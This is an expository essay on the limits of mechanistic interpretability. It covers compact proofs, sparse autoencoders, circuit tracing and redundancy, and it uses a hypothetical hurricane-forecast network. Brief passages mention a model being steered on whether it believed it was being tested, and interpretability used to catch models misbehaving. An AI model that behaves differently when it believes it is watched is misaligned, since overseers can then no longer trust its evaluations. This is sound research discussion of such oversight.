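The researchers compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. They also checked the method on 604 more networks, including some that take inputs of other lengths. To measure how much understanding a proof used, they counted how many numbers someone would still need to look up in the network after accepting the proof's assumptions. Brute force left about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000, and most of the shorter proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. In general, the shorter proofs used more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. More accurate understanding also gave better guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were better for networks whose attention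 came closer to the single simple pattern.

A tight guarantee therefore suggests that an explanation is accurate, and a short proof suggests that it is simple. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to assess any causal account of how a network works. The table shows a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, so a researcher still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler account.

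### Why noise makes proofs hard to scale

These networks had a single layer and lacked some of the parts that most transformers contain. Even so, one kind of shortcut failed completely. The weights that determine attention are the product of several grids of numbers, and Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each grid separately. Each error was small, but they didn't know how the errors would combine. They had to assume the worst, which gave a limit orders of magnitude larger than the true error and made the guarantee worthless.

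Such errors get worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the basic formula for a network with many layers:

error after this layer ≤ K · (error after the previous layer) + new error

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference in its input. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01. After 16 layers, the number in GraphCast, the limit is about 655. If the errors had only added up without stretching, the total would have been 0.16. In practice, many errors shrink or cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone explains why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens, which would be easier to obtain but would no longer be guarantees.

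Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Yip and colleagues applied it to the modular-addition network described earlier. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that Wu and colleagues applied it to a more general family of mathematical operations, where a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. People had to write all these proofs by hand, but the same paper shows how a computer could in principle construct one from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one set of features. For a small language model that writes children's stories, this method gives a meaningful limit within some single layers but not for the whole network.

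Other researchers have set out to prove something more modest, that an interpretation matches the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in networks that process images. They used a program called a verifier to prove that a circuit and the full network, given the same input, could never differ in output by more than a set amount anywhere in a region around chosen images. Researchers usually test a circuit only on a sample of inputs, and tiny changes to those inputs could break the match for circuits found that way. A proof over a whole region would help with the worry about idle units if the region included the warmer climate, but it would still establish only that the circuit agrees with the network.

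The results are less encouraging for language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far a sparse autoencoder's version of a layer could depart from the real activations when synonyms replaced words in a sentence. In an early layer of GPT-2, an older and fairly small model, they could typically guarantee that no activation was off by more than 1, which is about as much as rewording a sentence can change the activations themselves. The gap was larger in later layers, arguably too large for the features to mean much. This was not just because the proof method overestimated the gap, since the researchers also found actual inputs for which it grew.

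When Ladner and Althoff retrained one autoencoder to keep the guaranteed gap small, the gap shrank by about 90 per cent. But of the 20 features most active for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the most active after rewording. They think this is partly because GPT-2 is itself unstable. Verifiers also can't yet handle the full model, so the researchers examined each layer separately and used examples to estimate the range of activations reaching it.

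### What a guarantee covers

Even a proof of a complete weather network's average accuracy would not assure the planners that it works in all conditions. Gross and colleagues guarantee an average accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs, in which every sequence of four numbers is equally likely. The cubic proof's guarantee of 95.3 per cent would still hold if a network were wrong about every sequence containing only numbers below 29, since these are only 4.2 per cent of the total. Someone who used that network only for numbers below 29 would always get wrong answers, even though the proof was correct. Similarly, a weather network could have a guaranteed average accuracy over the past forty years and still fail whenever the sea was unusually warm.

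Researchers could state a different distribution and prove a new guarantee for it. For the rain forecast, they would need to know which states of the atmosphere are likely over a warmer sea, which they would probably have to get from a physical simulation. They would also need the right answers. The definition of "largest" is enough to pick out the largest of four numbers, but no definition gives the amount of rain a future hurricane will bring. A proof can show that a network agrees with a formula for rain, but not that actual rain follows the formula.

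Proofs would be more useful where theory supplies something definite to check. Water doesn't appear from nowhere, so a storm can't drop more rain than the moisture it held at the start and gathered on the way. Someone might prove that the network's forecasts stay within this limit at every sea temperature up to 35 degrees. That would be a reason to trust one aspect of the forecast in a climate nobody has observed, and it would not depend on the network's record. But the proof would still allow a wide range of rainfall figures for Jamaica, because a storm within the limit can drop most of its rain in the sea before it gets there.

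## Whether partial understanding reduces opacity or moves it

A proof about moisture would cover one aspect of the hurricane network's forecast and leave most of the network unexamined. Nearly all interpretability research produces partial understanding of this kind. Such understanding reduces opacity if it lets scientists answer a question that matters for trust and that they could not answer before, but it moves opacity if their answer depends on something they have examined no better than the network.

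Suppose the planners in Jamaica ask whether the rainfall forecast responds to sea temperature. Researchers find a feature that rises and falls with measured sea temperatures, turn it up and down, and watch the predicted rain change. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, so opacity has gone down. But suppose the first researchers had instead called it a sea-temperature feature only because a language model suggested the name from some maps. The planners' answer would then depend on the language model, and nobody would know how it chose the name. If someone checks the name, that might still be progress, since one doubtful name is much easier to check than a billion weights.

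Most measurements of how well researchers understand learned models come from language models, because the companies that build them have done the largest studies. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also tried on GraphCast and Walrus, come from the same work, so their problems carry over to scientific models.

### What an interpretation leaves out

A sparse autoencoder's version of a network's activations never matches the originals exactly. Researchers usually measure the match by

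explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always gave the mean would score 0. Whatever the features fail to explain is the residual.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, tried a harder test by replacing part of a language model with an interpretation of that part and checking whether the model still gave the same answers. The replacement was a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features predict the output of each layer's units and so can replace them. A version with 10 million features imitated an 18-layer model with an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, and one with 30 million imitated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, with an error of 21.7 per cent. When the features replaced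 the units in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stayed the same for about 50 per cent of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than usual, because the researchers had left out any that the original model got wrong or was at least 80 per cent sure of.

Removing the residual here changed half the answers, so unlike the residual in the modular-addition network, it can't be mostly noise. Better fitting may not get rid of it. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that choosing the feature values more carefully raised explained variance but only slightly reduced the part of the residual that no linear formula can predict from the activations.

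To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back in, so that the output exactly matches the original model's, and draw a graph of how features influence each other and the answer. The errors appear in the graph as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one sample graph, features and input words supplied about 80 per cent of the direct influence on the important nodes, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt, with the rest starting at error nodes.

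The residual can be largest where understanding would be most useful. Haiku refused a prompt, written with scrambled spelling and random capitals, that asked for a program to find passwords. Almost all the nodes in the graph for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike the text they had used to train the transcoder. Data from a warmer sea would also be unlike the data used in training.

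Even a graph without error nodes can omit the important step, because the method takes the model's attention as given and doesn't explain why the model attended to one place rather than another. For example, Haiku was asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature that is active after the letter B in the correct option, but it doesn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention.

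### Labels from another language model

Nobody could name 30 million features by hand, so researchers often give the job to a language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a common way to score the results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read passages that strongly activated a unit and described what they had in common. Then, using only that description, it predicted which of 20 new passages activated the unit. Half of them did, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Across 100 units, its accuracy averaged 86.6 per cent for a network designed to be interpretable and 56.5 per cent for a small ordinary network.

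A wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a feature in a weather network is active only for hurricanes in August, and a language model labels it "hurricanes". If the inactive examples are weather maps picked at random, hardly any of them will show a hurricane in another month, and the label will score almost perfectly. But the feature depends partly on the time of year, which scientists would need to know before using the network in a warmer climate. Williams and colleagues connect such cases with the older philosophical problem of what makes a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things.

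People make similar mistakes when they label features. Ameisen and colleagues could test Haiku's addition features on every sum in a range, and found that they had mislabelled several when relying only on examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for totals ending in 5. They expect labels to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

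*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), by another group at Anthropic, replaces the dictionary of features with plain-English descriptions of activations, written by language models. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Both are trained to bring the reconstructed activation closer to the original. For three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations of one layer.

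This training does not require the text to be true, and parts of it are demonstrably false. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the text might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers found that the general themes were usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared for several neighbouring words. These are sensible rules for using the tool, but they are based on its track record, and the copy that writes the descriptions is as opaque as the model it describes.

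### Trying the tools on random numbers

One way to check an interpretability tool is to run it on a network with random weights. MacMillan and Ouellette did this with GraphCast and saw a difference from the trained network, at least by eye, but the usual scores may not reveal one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined the Pythia family of language models. In many settings, autoencoders trained on randomised versions of these models reconstructed activations about as well as those trained on the original models, and their labels got similar scores. The reason may be that a random network passes on patterns already in the text.

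In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. The researchers fixed one of the two at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

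| Score | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders could learn too, so these numbers don't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing. In one version, each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions among Gemma's activations would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues claim only that good scores cannot certify an autoencoder's features, and they do establish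 this.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones. In this experiment, the most common 9 per cent of features produce about 59 per cent of all the activity, so an autoencoder can score well without finding many others. This is worrying for a weather network, because cyclones cover only about one point in 10,000.

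Methods for finding circuits can also disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored how necessary circuits in language models were to their tasks. The average score was 0.56 to 0.59 with one method of choosing the components and 0.11 to 0.14 with another. The choice between setting an ablated component to zero and setting it to its average made little difference.

### Parts that behave differently together

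Removing a model's components one at a time can understate their importance if others can do the same job. This happens in GPT-2 small, an old language model, when it has to supply the right name in sentences such as the earlier one about Anna and Ben. Some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, normally supply the name, and others take over if those fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how much the right name outscored the wrong one, a margin of 2.57 in the intact model. The effects of removing eleven of these heads one at a time added up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together reduced the margin by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects added up to roughly the effect of removing them together.

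Removing several features together can also have less effect than the sum of removing each one alone, just as closing a second valve on a pipe makes no difference once the first has stopped the water. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated features three at a time in a model of gene activity. The combined effect was only 56 to 59 per cent of the sum of the separate effects, and removing the third feature usually added almost nothing once the other two were gone.

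Researchers who study components one at a time can underestimate or overestimate their importance, and testing every combination is impractical. Thirty components have more than a billion combinations, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls exhaustive testing infeasible for real models. Researchers can test pairs, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) did for some early layers of GPT-2 small. It found that one layer partly compensated for two others in sentences about an event that "lasted from the year" one date to another. But testing pairs would not reveal a backup that takes over only when three components fail.

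The interpretability company Goodfire has a more ambitious answer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up a model's weights instead of its activations. They write each grid of weights W as a sum of very simple grids,

W ≈ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and train the pieces so that only a few are needed for any one input. To check that the others really are unnecessary, a program searches for the combination of removals that does most damage to the output, and training adjusts the pieces until the output survives. This guards against hidden backups better than removing parts one by one.

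So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have taken apart a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, about twice as many weights as GraphCast has. Their method assumes that the model is modular, meaning that it doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. They say that a network without this property could not be taken apart at all. They have only begun to study how the pieces interact.

### Twelve layers at 95 per cent

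Suppose researchers can account for 95 per cent of what matters in each of a network's 12 layers. If the losses multiply, the share they can account for from input to output is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

or about 54 per cent, even though each layer looks almost solved. To reach 95 per cent for the whole network, they would need about 99.6 per cent in every layer.

The losses multiply only if the account's failures in different layers are independent. Suppose the account of each of the twelve layers is right for 95 out of 100 storms. It is right about every layer for 95 storms if it fails on the same five each time, but for only 40 if it fails on a different five in each layer. Unless researchers know how the failures overlap, they can say only that the true figure lies between 40 and 95. Even 95 may not be enough for the planners, because the five failures might be the storms over the warmest water.

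Errors can also shrink or grow as they pass through the network, so the sum is a poor guide even to average performance. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder replaced units in 17 layers with an error of about 11.5 per cent. Multiplying the remaining 88.5 per cent across 17 layers would leave about 13 per cent, yet half the answers stayed the same. The two figures measure different things, and a fairly large error in the activations need not change the most likely word. When the researchers altered features, their account of the model matched the real model less well at greater distances. One layer later, the changes in the two pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over many layers the discrepancies compounded, and the predicted sizes of the changes could be very inaccurate.

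No single percentage measures how much of a large model anyone understands. The published reconstruction figures look high, but they describe the contents of layers on familiar text. The 50 per cent figure is closest to what a scientist would want, but it comes from a small model.

### Giving up on completeness

Some leading researchers no longer aim to understand a whole model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where it could measure success on today's models. Neel Nanda, whose study of modular addition is still the best example of a complete recovery, leads the team. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cited a case in which Anthropic wanted to influence whether a model believed it was being tested, and adding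 a direction to its activations worked better than more complex methods. The introduction to his interview with Rob Wiblin earlier that year described the more modest hope of picking up 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic in July 2026, also covers only part of a model. It describes a small set of representations that stand for words the model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. When the researchers suppressed this set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complicated reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside the set, and the researchers call their tool approximate and incomplete. According to Anthropic's summary, the set isn't involved in most of what a language model does.

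Goodfire's researchers still hope to explain whole models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of these groups, says the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it reaches most of its goals.

The more modest aim makes sense for a company that wants to catch a model misbehaving, because the company can combine several imperfect checks and benefit whenever one finds something. It suits climate scientists less well, because the planners need to know that nothing important is wrong with a particular forecast, and the missing 10 per cent of concepts could include the one that fails over a warm sea.

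### When partial understanding does help

An opaque tool can still lead to an answer that doesn't depend on the tool. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This prompted them to search the training data, where they found faulty examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. People can check those examples by reading them, and the examples would be faulty even if the descriptions had been wrong about the activations.

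Interventions can provide a similar check. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the tool's description of its activations indicated that it was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time. The evidence that this change affected the rhyme doesn't depend on the tool's descriptions being accurate.

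Scientists also divide up the work of understanding. No physicist knows the whole ATLAS simulation, but each part has someone who knows it and can answer questions about it. Interpretability researchers could divide up a network in the same way, with one group studying how it handles moisture and another how it handles wind. Each group would have to trust the others, so opacity would move for any one person but decrease for the community, provided that the parts still behave as described when they work together.

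Oh (2024) defends incomplete explanations in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, calling this philosophical position Computational Interpretabilism. Oh points out that human experts often make good decisions and then give partly reconstructed reasons for them. Studies have found that what experts attend to often differs from what they report. People accept their judgement anyway because it has proved reliable, so Oh thinks it would be inconsistent to demand a complete and accurate explanation from a network.

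Oh relies on two principles. The first, mediated understanding, is that scientists learn from a network through a cycle. They interpret the network, use the interpretation to form a hypothesis about the world, test the hypothesis with experiments, and use the results to improve the interpretation. For example, a network that diagnoses a disease might point doctors to a possible biological cause, which they can then investigate. The second, bounded factivity, is that an interpretation can be useful without being completely true, as long as researchers say what it leaves out and test it within those limits, as scientists already do with simplified models.

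This is a convincing defence of using interpretations to discover things, and the faulty training examples fit it well, although Oh was writing about scientific models. It is less convincing for the rain forecast, because nobody can experiment on sea conditions that don't exist yet, and an expert's record is no better a guide to unfamiliar cases than a network's. Oh also assumes that an interpretation captures something real about the network, and explicitly excludes methods that do no better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues showed that it can be hard to tell from the usual scores whether an autoencoder meets that condition.

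### Modules that hide each other's mistakes

Scientists also understand simulations only in parts, so a critic could say that networks are being held to an unfair standard. This objection is strengthened by Lenhard and Winsberg's argument that a climate model's behaviour comes from interactions between its modules. Modellers adjust the modules until the whole model performs well, so one module's success may depend on mistakes in others, and nobody can judge a single module from the whole model's performance.

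Suppose a climate model's clouds reflect 2 watts per square metre too little sunlight and its haze reflects 2 watts too much, so the planet as a whole reflects the right amount. If someone corrects only the clouds, the planet will reflect 2 watts too much and become too cold, and the correction will look like a mistake. GPT-2's backup heads cause the same kind of confusion, because the effect of changing one part depends on the state of the others.

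Climate modellers can check the parts of a model separately in a way that interpretability researchers mostly cannot. Each module in a climate model has a known function, so modellers can compare the simulated clouds with satellite observations and find the error without looking at the planet's temperature. Gleckler and colleagues traced the wrong flow of heat in the southern oceans to clouds in roughly this way. If Lenhard and Winsberg mean that modules can never be judged separately, cases like this count against their claim. But the comparison works only because everyone agrees on what the cloud module is supposed to produce. The parts of a neural network have no functions assigned in advance, so researchers have to establish that a feature represents clouds, and that later layers use it that way, before they can compare it with observations of clouds.

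### Why it is easier to lose trust than to gain it

Some image networks identify a fish partly by the fingers of the person holding it, an example Sharkey and colleagues take from earlier research. A marine biologist who learned this would have good reason not to use such a network on photographs of fish in the sea. If researchers had instead found a circuit that recognised fins correctly, the biologist would have gained much less, because the network might still rely on the fingers.

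Partial understanding is much better at undermining trust in a forecast than at justifying it. Suppose a forecast depends on ten steps, all of which must be sound, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Confirming one step raises that chance to about 39 per cent, while finding an unsound step reduces it to zero. Researchers can find an unsound step without examining all ten.

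A network may still deserve trust after researchers find an apparent shortcut. They may have mislabelled the feature, which they could check by editing the fingers out of the photographs. The shortcut may also be harmless for a particular use, such as sorting anglers' holiday pictures. A single sound circuit could establish trust if researchers also showed that the rest of the network hardly affects the answer, as they did with the compact proofs for networks that pick out the largest number.

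The same asymmetry exists in simulations. One wrong setting for cloud particles ruined CESM2's simulation of the last ice age, and evidence for its radiation formulas would not have fixed it, however strong. But a simulation's developers can list its modules, so each one they confirm leaves fewer to check, whereas researchers who confirm circuits in a network don't know how many they have yet to find.

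Modellers can also judge more easily whether a known fault matters, as they can with artificial viscosity. This is harder with the errors in the clouds and the haze. Finding one of them would not show that the model gets today's temperature wrong, because the other cancels it. In a warmer climate, though, the clouds would change and the haze might not, so the errors might no longer cancel. A modeller who knew about both would therefore have a specific reason to doubt the forecast for the end of the century.
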